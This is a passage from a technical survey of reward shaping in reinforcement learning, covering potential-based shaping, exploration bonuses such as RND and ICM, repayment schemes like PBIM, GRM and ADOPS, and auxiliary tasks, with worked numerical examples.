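| Value of the move before the update | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reward | 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0 |
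| Discounted best value in state 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Error | 0.4 + 0 − 0 = 0.4 | 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Change in value | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value after the update | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The two values still differ by 0.5, the potential of state 1, so the same argument applies to every later update. The agents also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as their rule for choosing depends only on the differences between action values in a state. Most common rules do, including ε-greedy, which takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest value.

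A potential therefore acts like a prior belief about how good each state is, and experience gradually replaces it. At a learning rate of 0.5, each update halves the weight of an entry's own starting value, leaving about 0.1% after ten updates (though the entry also takes in starting values from its neighbours). The potential depends only on the state, so all actions in a state start with equal values and the agent has to try them. In state 1, after one try of each, the shaped agent values going right at 0.2 and going left at −0.25, so it prefers the correct direction before it has ever reached the goal.

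A bad prior can greatly slow learning. Wiewiora points out that if values start too low in a task with a distant goal, the agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. If they start high enough and actions have deterministic outcomes, the time is only polynomial. He recommends that designers who use a table initialize its values to the potential function Φ and leave the rewards unchanged.

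The equivalence fails when the potential changes during training, because a fixed starting table can't reproduce those changes. It also fails when a final state is mistakenly given a nonzero potential, which changes the task for the shaped agent. Neural networks share weights across states, so they have no separate entries to set. Wiewiora left such cases open but suggested shaping might still be useful in them, because the potential can be any function of the state.

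### Why a constant shift matters

If a potential acts as a starting estimate, its effect must depend on the estimates the agent already has. Müller and Kudenko tested this in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They first used the optimal values V* as potentials in a 25×25 grid. As in the chain, optimal actions received a shaped reward of zero and all others received a negative reward. Even with this perfect guidance, agents whose value estimates started at 1 or −1 failed to learn the route within 100,000 steps.

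When the agent's value estimates start at 1, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all, possibly many times. When they start at −1, a poor action can look better than the untried ones, and the agent repeats it. Agents whose estimates started at zero learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable, because untried actions tied with the optimal ones. The best starting value was very close to zero. The paper gives it as 0.01, but its reasoning requires a value just below zero, so that an optimal action ranks above the untried ones after one try.

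When all values start at Q_init, the first update raises the value of an action only if its shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q_init. The designer wants this to happen for steps towards higher potential and no others. Suppose each step in the chain gives a reward of −1 and the values start at zero. The shaped reward in state 1 is then −0.6 for going right and −1.5 for going left. Both are below zero, so whichever action the agent tries first looks worse than the one it has not tried.

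Adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state can fix this:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1), with b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r

where r is the usual reward per step. Like the constant potential in the previous section, this adds b to every reward except the last. In the chain b is 1, which changes the two rewards to 0.4 and −0.5, so a single try of going right is enough to make the agent repeat it. The shift doesn't change how complete policies rank, but it does change how the first result compares with the untried alternatives.

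A second problem is that the potential can rise too slowly. A step towards the goal has a positive shaping reward only if it raises the potential by more than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. Suppose the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the 48 moves that cross a 25×25 grid. At γ = 0.95, the shaping reward for correct steps turns negative after about 40% of the way. Müller and Kudenko therefore used a potential of 32 to the power of Φ, which grows by about 7.5% per step in this example. Growth of 5.3% offsets the discount, so every correct step has a positive shaping reward.

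The shift was tested in three tasks. The grid agents used Q-learning with starting values of −1, 0 and 1, and the other agents used DQN.

| Task | Reward | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 1 at the goal | only the calculated shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps |
| Grid | −1 per step | only the calculated shift led to it, and only in some runs |
| Cart Pole: keep a pole upright on a moving cart | 1 per step | b ≤ 0 beat no shaping, and b > 0 scored close to zero |
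| Mountain Car | −1 per step | only b = 0 and b = 1 were reliable, and b = 1 was best |

With the goal reward, the right shifts were only −0.05, 0 and 0.05 per step, but at γ = 0.95 a shift of 0.05 per step is equivalent to changing every starting value by 1.

The failed runs with −1 per step have a different cause. The shift cannot apply to a final state, whose potential must stay at zero, so it makes every ending look attractive. In the chain with b = 1, the step into the goal has a shaped reward of 8. If time runs out while the agent is in state 0, the last step there has a reward of 9. An agent trained for only a few episodes can learn to favor the place where time ran out. Some of the grid agents kept returning to such a place, while the others learned very quickly. This did not happen in Mountain Car, where results varied little between runs.

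### Shaping in PPO and SAC

Whether a potential affects the agent's learning at all also depends on how many rewards the agent adds up before it evaluates an action. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim raise this point in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026). Methods such as PPO usually evaluate an action by summing rewards over many steps, and most of the shaping terms in that sum cancel. SAC updates its values from one step at a time, so each step's shaping reward enters an update directly.

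If PPO adds up n rewards after an action in state s₀ and then uses its critic's estimate V′ for the rest, the shaped advantage is

(sum of the n discounted task rewards) + γⁿ[V′(s_n) + Φ(s_n)] − [V′(s₀) + Φ(s₀)]

Early in training, when V′ is near zero, shaping adds γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀) to the n-step return. The last term is the same for every action in s₀, so it cannot help the agent choose. If the sum runs to the end of the episode, Φ(s_n) is zero and no guidance remains. In the chain, if an agent in state 1 waits until the end of the episode to update, shaping adds −0.5 whichever way the agent went first. If it updates after one step, shaping adds 0.4 for going right and −0.5 for going left. Once the critic has learned the shaped values, V′ + Φ equals the original value, and the potential cancels for any n.

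PPO normally averages over sums of different lengths, and a setting λ controls how much the longer sums count. With a critic at zero, the next state's potential has a weight of γ(1 − λ). At γ = 0.99 and the common choice λ = 0.95, this is about 0.05, compared with 0.99 for a one-step method. The remaining weight is spread over later states, which blurs the guidance, but the guidance disappears only at λ = 1. Juliani and colleagues used SAC in their main experiments for this reason, but they did not compare it with PPO.

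### Breadcrumbs for a simple explorer

Rewards that are not potential-based can change learning speed even more. Dann, Mansour and colleagues analysed this for ε-greedy agents in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022). They compare three versions of a grid task whose episodes last 13 steps, just long enough to reach the goal without a detour. The first version gives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing else. The second adds a small reward, or breadcrumb, every B steps along the shortest path to the goal. In the third, the breadcrumbs lead to the bottom left corner, away from the goal. Each breadcrumb is worth 1/(2H), where H is the episode length, and counts only once. The best policy is the same in all three versions.

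An ε-greedy agent mostly follows its current policy and occasionally deviates, so it finds an improvement easily if only a few actions have to change. The myopic exploration gap measures this. For the agent's current policy π, it is the largest value of

(V^π′ − V^π)/√c

over all alternative policies π′. Here c is the smallest number, at least 1, such that neither π nor π′ visits any state and action at any step more than c times as often as the exploring agent does. The gap is large if a better policy exists that the agent often stumbles on. Dann and colleagues prove that the number of episodes an agent spends on bad policies is at most proportional to 1/gap², apart from factors for the size of the problem. They also construct problems where this dependence is unavoidable.

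The table gives the result for four actions per state (A = 4), ε = 0.1 and a breadcrumb every three steps.

| Reward | Gap of the hardest policies to improve | 1/gap² |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | ½(ε/A)^(H/2) | 2.7 × 10²¹ |
| Breadcrumbs towards the goal | at least (ε/A)^(B/2)/(2H) | at most 4.3 × 10⁷ |
| Breadcrumbs away from the goal | ½(ε/A)^(H/2) | 2.7 × 10²¹ |

These figures are for comparison and don't predict training time. With helpful breadcrumbs, the agent has to change at most three actions to find the next reward. With misleading ones, it learns just as easily at first, because each breadcrumb is close to the last. Once it has collected them all, finding the goal is as hard as it would be without any.

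Potential-based shaping doesn't change this gap for an agent with a table of values, because the gap depends on differences between the returns of policies. Dann and colleagues reconcile this with the success of shaping in practice by using a tree in which the agent chooses between two branches at each level and only one leaf has a reward. A tree with 20 levels has 524,288 leaves. They shape the reward so that the agent receives 1 for the correct first choice and −1 for the first wrong turn after it.

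If all values start at zero, the agent recognises each wrong turn after one try and needs on the order of H/ε episodes, which is 200 for 20 levels and ε = 0.1. If the values start at −1, a wrong turn only confirms the agent's estimate, so it has to find the rest of the path by luck, which takes hundreds of thousands of episodes. The speed therefore comes from the starting values, as Wiewiora's result would suggest, and not from more effective random exploration.

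### Ruling out parts of the environment

An agent that explores systematically can use guidance to avoid whole regions. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, worked out how much data this saves. Their agent receives a guess Ṽ(s) at the optimal value of each state and learns a model of the transitions. It doesn't add the guess to the reward. The guess limits how optimistic the agent can be, in two ways:

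- The agent adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, which shrinks with the square root of the number of tries. The guess sets the size of the bonus, which would otherwise depend on the length of the episode.
- The agent never values a state at more than βṼ(s), where β is a margin for error of at least 1.

The proof assumes that the optimal value is at most βṼ(s) in every state, so the guess Ṽ(s) can be too low by at most a factor of β. It also assumes that the agent knows the reward function, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that each state can be reached at only one step of an episode.

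Suppose an agent stands between two corridors. The best route is on the left and is worth 8, and the guess for the right corridor is 3. With β = 1.5, the agent can't value the right corridor at more than 4.5, so it stops going there once it has learned where the entrance leads. With β = 3, the limit is 9, which is more than 8, so the agent has to explore further. In general, the agent can discard any state it can reach only through an action whose upper limit is clearly below the value of the best action.

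Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning as regret, the total return an agent loses compared with the best policy. Over T episodes, and leaving out logarithms and terms that grow more slowly with T, their bound is

HβṼ_max √(|S_remain||A|T)

where S_remain is the set of states that the agent cannot rule out and Ṽ_max is the largest guess. The corresponding bound without shaping has H² in front and counts all states. Ruling out half the states therefore cuts the bound by only 29%, because the number of states is under the square root. The other saving can be larger. If H is 100, Ṽ_max is 10 and β is 1.5, the factor HβṼ_max is 1,500, compared with 10,000 for H².

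In simulated mazes, agents that used the guess in both ways had the lowest regret. Limiting the values usually helped more than scaling the bonus. The benefit was large in a maze with a useless corridor on one side of the start, and much smaller in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Margins of 1.2 and 1.5 gave similar results, but very large margins slowed learning, especially in the corridors. Gupta and colleagues made their guesses by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, so the experiments don't show how well a person's guesses would work.

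Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) proved a related result for actual potential-based rewards in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*. Their agent learns values without a model and starts them at zero. The potential of each state must be at least its optimal value and at most H. By Wiewiora's equivalence, this amounts to starting the values too high, but closer to the truth than the usual H. For the actions that such a potential helps to rule out, the regret bound grows with H⁵ instead of H⁶. Both bounds are upper limits, so the actual reduction in regret could be smaller or larger than a factor of H.

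### Three principles for faster learning

Designers who know the policy they want can search for the reward that lets an agent learn it fastest, as Sowerby, Zhou and Littman did in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022). They first drew about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava pit. Only 5,000 made the intended policy optimal. Q-learning agents trained on those 5,000 differed widely in how often their preferred action matched the intended one over 10,000 steps.

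Two properties of a reward helped explain the differences. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state, and a larger gap makes the best action easier to recognise. The subjective discount is the lowest discount factor at which the intended policy is still optimal, so a low one means the agent can find the right action without looking far ahead. Agents tended to learn faster when the subjective discount was low. Sowerby and colleagues then wrote a linear program that keeps all rewards between −1 and 1 and maximises the smallest action gap for a chosen subjective discount. In the grid, the agent took 88,364 correct actions in 100,000 steps with the resulting reward, compared with 83,666 with the standard reward.

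Three principles drawn from this work were tested on a chain of 60 states, with the goal at the right end and a discount factor of γ = 0.95.

Agents learned faster from a reward of −1 per step than from a reward of 1 at the goal, and combining the two worked about as well as the penalty alone. The starting values explain this difference better than the action gap, to which Sowerby and colleagues relate it. At γ = 0.95, subtracting 1 from every reward before the end of the episode has the same effect on learning as starting all values at 20. The action gap is 0.0485 with the penalty and 0.0024 with the goal reward, but multiplying the goal reward by 20 would make the gaps equal without giving the agent anything to learn from before it reached the goal.

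**Subgoal rewards work better when they rise towards the goal.** In one experiment, every third state in a chain was a subgoal. With a reward of −0.7 at each subgoal, −1 elsewhere and 1 at the goal, agents learned more slowly than with no subgoals. Stepping back and forth across a subgoal gives an average reward of −0.85 per step, while walking right towards the goal gives −0.9 until the goal is near, so the two are almost equally attractive far from the goal. When the subgoal rewards rose along the chain, the subjective discount fell from 0.951 to 0.823 and agents learned much faster.

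Dense rewards help only if they are well designed. When every state could have its own reward, the linear program produced a jagged pattern of rewards with a subjective discount of 0.21. All the rewards before the goal were negative, so no state along the way was more attractive than finishing. A different dense reward, with an action gap close to zero, performed much worse.

Solving the linear program requires the transitions and the intended policy, which a designer rarely knows in a large problem. The experiments are also small, and most of them use only Q-learning. The warning about equal subgoal rewards probably applies more widely, because the arithmetic behind it doesn't depend on the algorithm.

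### Signs of misleading guidance

Guidance can mislead an agent even if the potential comes from data. Li and colleagues describe a robot learning to keep its balance. The true optimal value is 5.0 when the robot is unstable and 5.5 when it is stable, so a correct potential gives a shaping reward of 0.5 for regaining balance. They also estimate the values from records of a bad demonstrator that reacts to something the robot cannot observe. These estimates are −23 for unstable and −42 for stable, so the shaping reward for regaining balance becomes −19.

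The clearest sign of such a mistake is a training curve that stays below the curve of an agent without guidance. Juliani and colleagues found this in 18 simulated robot tasks where they hid some sensor readings from the learner. Potentials that ignored the hidden readings lowered the average score to 85% or 96% of the score without shaping, depending on how the researchers estimated the potential. Potentials designed to allow for hidden information raised it to 129%. In one version of Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, unshaped agents scored 3,321 points, while agents with one of the misleading potentials scored only 1,038. The theorem about optimal policies applied to all these agents, but the misleading potentials still lowered scores over a million training steps.

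As in the network-defence experiments, the curve has to show the task objective, not the training reward. Plotting each run separately also helps. In the grid with a penalty per step, some of Müller and Kudenko's runs succeeded quickly and others got stuck, so their average looks like slow learning in every run.

When a learning curve shows that an agent is stuck, counting its visits to each state can show where. With misleading breadcrumbs, the counts would probably be high along the trail and in the bottom left corner, and stay near zero around the goal. Gupta and colleagues mapped visits partway through training to compare agents with and without shaping in their corridors. Such a map can show that an agent is still exploring a region that good guidance should have ruled out.

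A learner may visit one place often for a harmless reason, such as a narrow passage on the best route, so the designer also needs to check what happens there. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, a demonstrator that could sense the wind crossed a dangerous route beside lava only when the air was still. Potentials estimated from its records made this route look good to a learner that could not sense the wind. The learner kept taking the route and being punished there, which slowed its learning. By counting how many of those visits ended in the lava, a designer could have identified the potentials as the likely cause of the slow learning.

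## Using exploration bonuses and auxiliary tasks

The shaping rewards in the last two sections encode knowledge of a particular task. Designers who lack that knowledge often use exploration bonuses and auxiliary tasks, which are more general. An exploration bonus is an added reward for novelty or surprise, such as when the agent reaches a state it has rarely visited. An auxiliary task is a prediction or control problem that the agent learns alongside the main one, such as predicting the next reward.

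Exploration bonuses and auxiliary tasks are easy to confuse because the same signal can serve as either. Suppose a program measures how much a game's screen changes at each step. If the designer adds this number to the score and trains the agent on the sum, the number is a bonus, and it can change which policy is best. If a second policy learns to change the screen while the main policy still learns from the score alone, changing the screen is an auxiliary task. This task can affect the main policy only indirectly, through network layers the two policies share or through the experience they collect.

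### Bonuses for rarity and surprise

An agent with an exploration bonus learns from the reward

r = r_task + β r_bonus

where β sets the weight of the bonus. A simple choice for r_bonus is 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s. This works in a small grid, but in a video game the same screen rarely appears twice, so almost every count would be 1.

Pseudo-counts extend the idea to images. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe how they work. A model estimates the probability ρ of seeing an image, given the images so far. Training the model once more on the same image raises the estimate to ρ′. If the model worked by counting, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of images. Solving these two equations for N gives

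N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If one more look at an image raises its probability from 0.04 to 0.0495, its pseudo-count is about 4 and its bonus is 0.5.

Other bonuses use the error of a prediction. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) predicts the features of the next state from the current state and action, and the bonus is the squared error:

r_bonus = ‖predicted features of s′ − actual features of s′‖²

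Random network distillation (RND) doesn't predict the future at all. It passes the current state through a neural network f whose weights are random and never change, and trains a second network f̂ to copy the output:

r_bonus = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The copy is good for states that resemble those the agent has already visited and poor for unfamiliar ones.

### The attraction of noise

A prediction error can stay high for reasons unrelated to novelty. Suppose the starting cell of the 3×3 grid contains a screen that shows 0 or 1 at random on every step. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 however long the agent watches. If the bonus is β times this error, watching forever is worth 0.25β/(1 − γ), or 2.5β at γ = 0.9. Walking to the goal is worth 0.729, so watching is better for any β above 0.29. At γ = 0.99, this threshold falls to about 0.04.

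Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Burda and colleagues demonstrated it in 2018 by putting such a screen in a simulated maze. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes that experiment and mentions a programmer whose agent ran into the problem in a Pokémon game, where the bushes flicker.

ICM offers some protection against random distractions. It learns its features by predicting which action the agent took between two states, so it tends to ignore anything the agent's actions don't affect. It should ignore a screen that flickers by itself, but may not ignore one that changes at random when the agent presses a button. RND avoids the problem when the same few pictures recur, because its target for each picture never changes. But a screen of 20×20 black and white pixels can show 2⁴⁰⁰ different pictures, and both RND and simple counts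 could treat these as new for a very long time.

RND can also encourage risk-taking. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which is full of traps, agents trained with RND tend to seek out danger once they have used up the easy bonuses. Earlier researchers named this behaviour "dancing with skulls", according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

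The effect of a bonus on the final policy depends largely on whether the bonus fades. A bonus of β/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, falls to 1% of β after 10,000 visits. If the agent keeps visiting every state, the bonus eventually becomes too small to change which policy is best and affects only how the agent learns it. A bonus that never fades, such as prediction error on random noise, can change the best policy permanently, as can a bonus based on visit counts that reset each episode.

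### One hard game and fifty-nine others

In the late 2010s, Montezuma's Revenge was the main test for exploration bonuses, because an agent must take many correct actions before it scores any points. Researchers reported rising scores, but they often changed the learning algorithm and the amount of training along with the bonus. Taïga and colleagues therefore tested several bonuses on the same agent, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. They trained it for 200 million frames per game and compared the results with ε-greedy exploration.

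On Montezuma's Revenge, the baseline did poorly and ICM was only slightly better, while RND and two kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points. The older pseudo-counts did as well as RND, which suggests that much of the reported progress had come from stronger agents.

The advantage did not carry over to other games. In six others that researchers had classified as hard to explore, the bonuses made no visible difference, except in Gravitar, where the baseline was clearly better. That classification dated from when a basic DQN agent with ε-greedy exploration failed at these games, and Rainbow was a stronger learner. In five games from an older training set, four of them easy to explore, one kind of pseudo-count did worse than the baseline in every game except Seaquest, while RND and ICM matched the baseline but never beat it. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores in a few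 and lowered them by a roughly equal amount in others.

Taïga and colleagues tested whether the choice of tuning game or the length of training explained their result. They had tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, so they retuned two of them on five other games, but the overall result was the same. They also extended training to a billion frames on the hard games, and none of the methods benefited.

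*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), an earlier version of the study, notes that the test used only RND's bonus and left out other techniques that had been critical to RND's original score. The results therefore apply to the bonuses themselves, not to the best systems that use them. The most consistent gains came from a method without a bonus, which explores by adding adjustable noise to the network's weights. The noise doesn't change the agent's objective, which is still the game's own score.

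### Repaying the bonus

A designer can keep a bonus and remove its effect on the best policy by making the agent pay it back. This is the idea behind potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when it receives no further bonus and loses everything it has collected. Because of discounting, a later repayment has to be larger. If F_n is the bonus on step n, counting from zero, and the episode has N steps, the added reward on the last step is

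−(F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ)

Generalized reward matching (GRM) lets the designer choose when to cancel out each bonus with a later deduction. The main version makes the deduction D steps after the bonus, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. The table shows the added rewards in a four-step episode with γ = 0.9.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
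| Original bonus | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| PBIM | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.77 |
| GRM with D = 1 | 0.3 | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.11 |

The discounted sum of the original bonuses is 0.561, and with either method the sum is zero. Once the agent reaches step t, any bonus it collects from step t onward is canceled by the repayment of that bonus. This leaves only the repayment of earlier bonuses, which the agent can no longer change. All actions at step t therefore lose the same amount, as with an ordinary potential. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM and potential-based shaping cover the same set of added rewards.

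The proof holds only if episodes end and bonuses don't depend on later actions. Counts, ICM and RND meet the second condition. Empowerment, a bonus for states where the agent's actions strongly influence what follows, usually doesn't. If a later action can change the size of an earlier bonus, it also changes the debt, and the cancellation fails.

If the later repayment cancels the bonus completely, a perfect learner gains nothing from it. A real agent benefits only because it learns about the bonus before it learns about the repayment. Forbes and colleagues therefore see a long delay between the two as useful. But a long delay can also mislead the agent, because positive bonuses then make the end of an episode look bad, even when the agent has just reached the goal. To reduce this effect, they subtract a running average from each bonus, a step they call normalisation.

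They tested the methods in DoorKey, a small grid world in which an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal that gives a reward of 1. The bonus was α/n, where n is the number of visits to the current position in the same episode, counted separately with and without the key. An agent that is about to reach the goal can gain α/(n + 1) by waiting a step, but the delay reduces the discounted goal reward by 1 − γ. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, this loss is always larger than the bonus. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting increases the return for up to three steps in a newly visited cell, and a detour through unvisited cells adds five times as much bonus as it loses through discounting.

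The next table gives the training needed and the average length of an episode afterwards. PBIM and GRM are the normalised versions.

| Method | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99: millions of training steps | Episode length | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995: millions of training steps | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 | 35.9 | never learned | 634.8 |
| Original bonus | 1.46 | 37.3 | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 1.67 | 36.4 | 1.26 | 51.2 |
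| GRM with D = 10 | 1.85 | 36.8 | 1.19 | 38.0 |
| GRM with D = 1 | 0.87 | 36.9 | 1.67 | 37.5 |

With the small bonus, all the agents ended up with similar routes. With the large bonus, the original version led to long detours, as the calculation predicts, and both GRM versions removed them. PBIM has the same guarantee, but its agent still took 51 steps. The short route was the best policy under its reward, but the agent had not learned it within 10 million steps. The agent trained using PBIM without normalisation never learned the task in this setting.

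Each row seems to describe a single training run with 16 copies of the environment, so small differences in speed may be due to chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the difference between 62 and 38 steps.

### Correcting only the misleading part

Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) subtracts exploration bonuses at the end of an episode, which causes a serious problem in long games. In the 2025 experiments by Forbes and colleagues, an episode of Montezuma's Revenge can last 4,500 steps. At γ = 0.99, a bonus from the first step grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁹ before PBIM subtracts it. The PBIM agents quickly learned to stand still and never scored a point.

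The repayment in PBIM and GRM also cancels bonuses that do no harm. For example, a bonus that always equals the task reward doubles every return without changing the ranking of policies, but both methods would still cancel it. Forbes and colleagues therefore proposed action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which changes a bonus only when it would reverse the ranking of actions.

ADOPS needs separate estimates for the task reward and the bonus. Let V_E and V_I be the values of the current state for the two rewards under the agent's current policy, and let Q_E be the task value of an action. With a bonus F and a next state s′, the combined value of the action is

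Q_E + F + γV_I(s′)

ADOPS compares the action's combined value with V_E + V_I. If the action is worse for the task than the current policy (Q_E < V_E), ADOPS reduces the bonus until the combined value is just below V_E + V_I. If the action is at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises the bonus until the combined value is at least V_E + V_I. If the combined value already meets the relevant condition, ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged.

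For example, let V_E be 1, V_I be 0.5 and γ be 0.9. An action with Q_E = 0.8 and a bonus of 0.6 leads to a state where V_I(s′) is 0.5. Its combined value is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.85, which is more than V_E + V_I = 1.5, so ADOPS cuts the bonus by slightly more than 0.35. Another action with Q_E = 1.1 has no bonus and leads to a state where V_I(s′) is 0.2. Its combined value is 1.1 + 0.18 = 1.28, which is less than 1.5, so ADOPS adds 0.22.

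This method doesn't require episodes to end or bonuses to be independent of later actions. But its second correction may only produce a tie between the better action and the current one, so the proof assumes that training doesn't settle on a policy if switching one action looks no worse before the switch and switching back looks worse after it. The proof also assumes that the value estimates become accurate, which is difficult in a game where the agent rarely scores. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a variant, ADOPES, that starts with the unchanged bonus and phases in the correction during training.

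They compared these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, with PPO as the learner and RND as the bonus. They didn't clip the game's rewards, because clipping can itself change which policy is best. They also tested policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which reduces the weight of the bonus to zero, in this case by halfway through training. PIES did well at first, but its scores fell as the bonus disappeared, and they never recovered. Both versions of GRM scored significantly lower than plain RND.

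All the ADOPS variants scored higher than GRM and PIES. Only ADOPES scored significantly higher than plain RND, which does not guarantee that the best policy is preserved (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each method). Since Forbes and colleagues tried three variants, this is weak evidence that ADOPES improves on RND. The failure of PBIM and the weaker results of GRM are more informative, because both methods had worked well in the small grid. Preserving the best policy did not help agents that were still far from finding it.

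Bonuses that change over time cause further difficulties in practice. An agent that learns from stored experience may reuse a bonus for a state that is no longer new. Bahrpeyma lists replay of stored experience, learned value estimates and reward normalisation among the features of modern agents that can affect such guarantees. How quickly a reward can change without destabilising the learner is still an open question.

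### Bonuses for what an agent knows

An ordinary state doesn't record what the agent has learned, so a novelty bonus is hard to interpret as a measure of how good a state is. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) therefore includes the agent's whole history in the state. This turns learning into a decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the agent starts with beliefs about which environment it is in. An action can then be valuable because it leads to a better place or because the agent learns something useful from it.

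They split the value of a state s with history h accordingly:

V*(s, h) = V*(s, h₀) + [V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)]

Here h₀ is the history at the start, when the agent has learned nothing. The first term is the value of opportunity, which is what the place itself is worth given the agent's initial beliefs. The part in brackets is the value of information. Suppose one of 100 levers gives a reward and the agent pulls a wrong one. It has received no reward, but only 99 candidates remain, so its information has value. Watching random pictures on a screen adds to the history without helping the agent earn more reward, so that information has no value.

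A mismatch between a bonus and the value it stands for can explain several failures. Prediction error stands in for the value of information, and it fails when the errors come from noise. Some designers instead reward an agent for avoiding surprise, which makes sense where unpredictable places are dangerous, but in a safe environment the same reward can lead the agent to stare at a blank wall.

Lidayan and colleagues then apply potential-based shaping to histories instead of places:

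F = γΦ(h_t) − Φ(h_(t−1))

For the levers, Φ could be the number of different levers the agent has tried. At γ = 0.9, an agent that has tried k levers gets an added reward of 0.9 − 0.1k for pulling a new lever and −0.1k for pulling an old one, so a new lever always earns 0.9 more than an old one. Once the agent has tried all 100, the added reward is −10 whatever it does, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends. In the experiment, DQN agents with this bonus tried more levers and still settled on the right one. Agents with a bonus for varying their recent pulls kept switching between the right lever and others.

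The general result covers any potential that is bounded and never falls during training. The final potential stays in the episode's return, as in the example from Grześ. Early in training, this can change which policy is best, because a policy that learns something new gains an advantage. But a bounded potential can't keep rising by a fixed amount forever, so this advantage approaches zero as training continues. The designer can't be sure when the advantage has become negligible, because a potential that has been flat for a long time may rise again.

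PBIM avoids the early bias by cancelling all bonuses before the episode ends. Lidayan and colleagues object that it should not cancel bonuses for gaining information, because the agent can still use that information in the next episode.

They tested their approach in Mountain Car, with PPO and a reward of −1 per step. A direct bonus for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley led the car to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential preserved the best policy but didn't help learning, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back to gather speed. The potential that worked was the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training, smoothed over time. It never penalised rolling back, and agents reached the goal sooner without exploiting the bonus.

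A related theorem concerns meta-learning, in which an outer program trains an agent to learn well across many tasks. According to the theorem, any potential over histories preserves the best learning strategy. Lidayan and colleagues tested this with agents that had ten pulls on two levers, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%. The outer program at first produced agents that switched levers too often, so the researchers encouraged them to stay with the first lever that paid out. Doing this with a direct bonus produced agents that stayed even when that lever was the bad one. Using a potential instead sped up training, and the agents still reached the best strategy.

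The same idea suggests a way to fix curiosity bonuses. The designer would split the bonus into two potentials, one for how unfamiliar a place is to a fixed model and one for the best accuracy the agent's own model has achieved on a fixed set of examples. The agent can't keep raising that accuracy by watching noise, and it gains nothing by staying in an unfamiliar place because the place's potential is fixed. The designer can occasionally replace the fixed model and the examples between episodes.

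### Auxiliary tasks and shared features

Auxiliary tasks became prominent with UNREAL, an agent that Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, built on an actor-critic method called A3C. A3C's network turns screen images into features, which are internal numbers that its policy and value estimates use. UNREAL trains the same network on three further tasks:

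- **Pixel control.** Additional policies learn to change the pixels in each part of the screen as much as possible. They never control the agent.
- **Reward prediction.** From a few recent frames, the network predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero.
- **Value replay.** The network practises its value estimates on stored experience.

The training program minimises a weighted sum of losses:

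L = L_A3C + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC L_PC + λ_RP L_RP

Reward prediction shows why an extra task can be safer than an extra reward. If only one frame in a thousand leads to a reward, a network gets too few examples to learn to recognise such frames. UNREAL therefore selects stored sequences so that half of them end in a reward. If it learned its value estimates from this selection, it would badly overestimate how often rewards occur. But it uses the reward predictor only to train the shared features, so the distortion doesn't enter the value estimates directly.

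On a set of three-dimensional maze games, UNREAL averaged 87% of expert human performance, compared with 54% for A3C, and learned about ten times faster. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better features and how much from using stored experience more often.

An auxiliary task can still harm the main policy if the network is too small for both. Suppose a network has room for one feature and has to predict two independent signals, x for the main task and y for the auxiliary task, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The feature can be any mixture ax + by with a² + b² = 1. With squared errors and an auxiliary weight of λ, the lowest total loss is

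(1 − a²) + λ(1 − b²) = 1 + (λ − 1)a²

If λ is below 1, the best feature is x and the main task doesn't suffer. If λ is above 1, the best feature is y and the main prediction becomes useless. With room for two features, the network can predict both signals perfectly at any λ. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) raises a similar concern about UNREAL, that too much weight on pixel control could bias the features towards whatever changes the screen most and perhaps lead the agent to seek out random-looking states.

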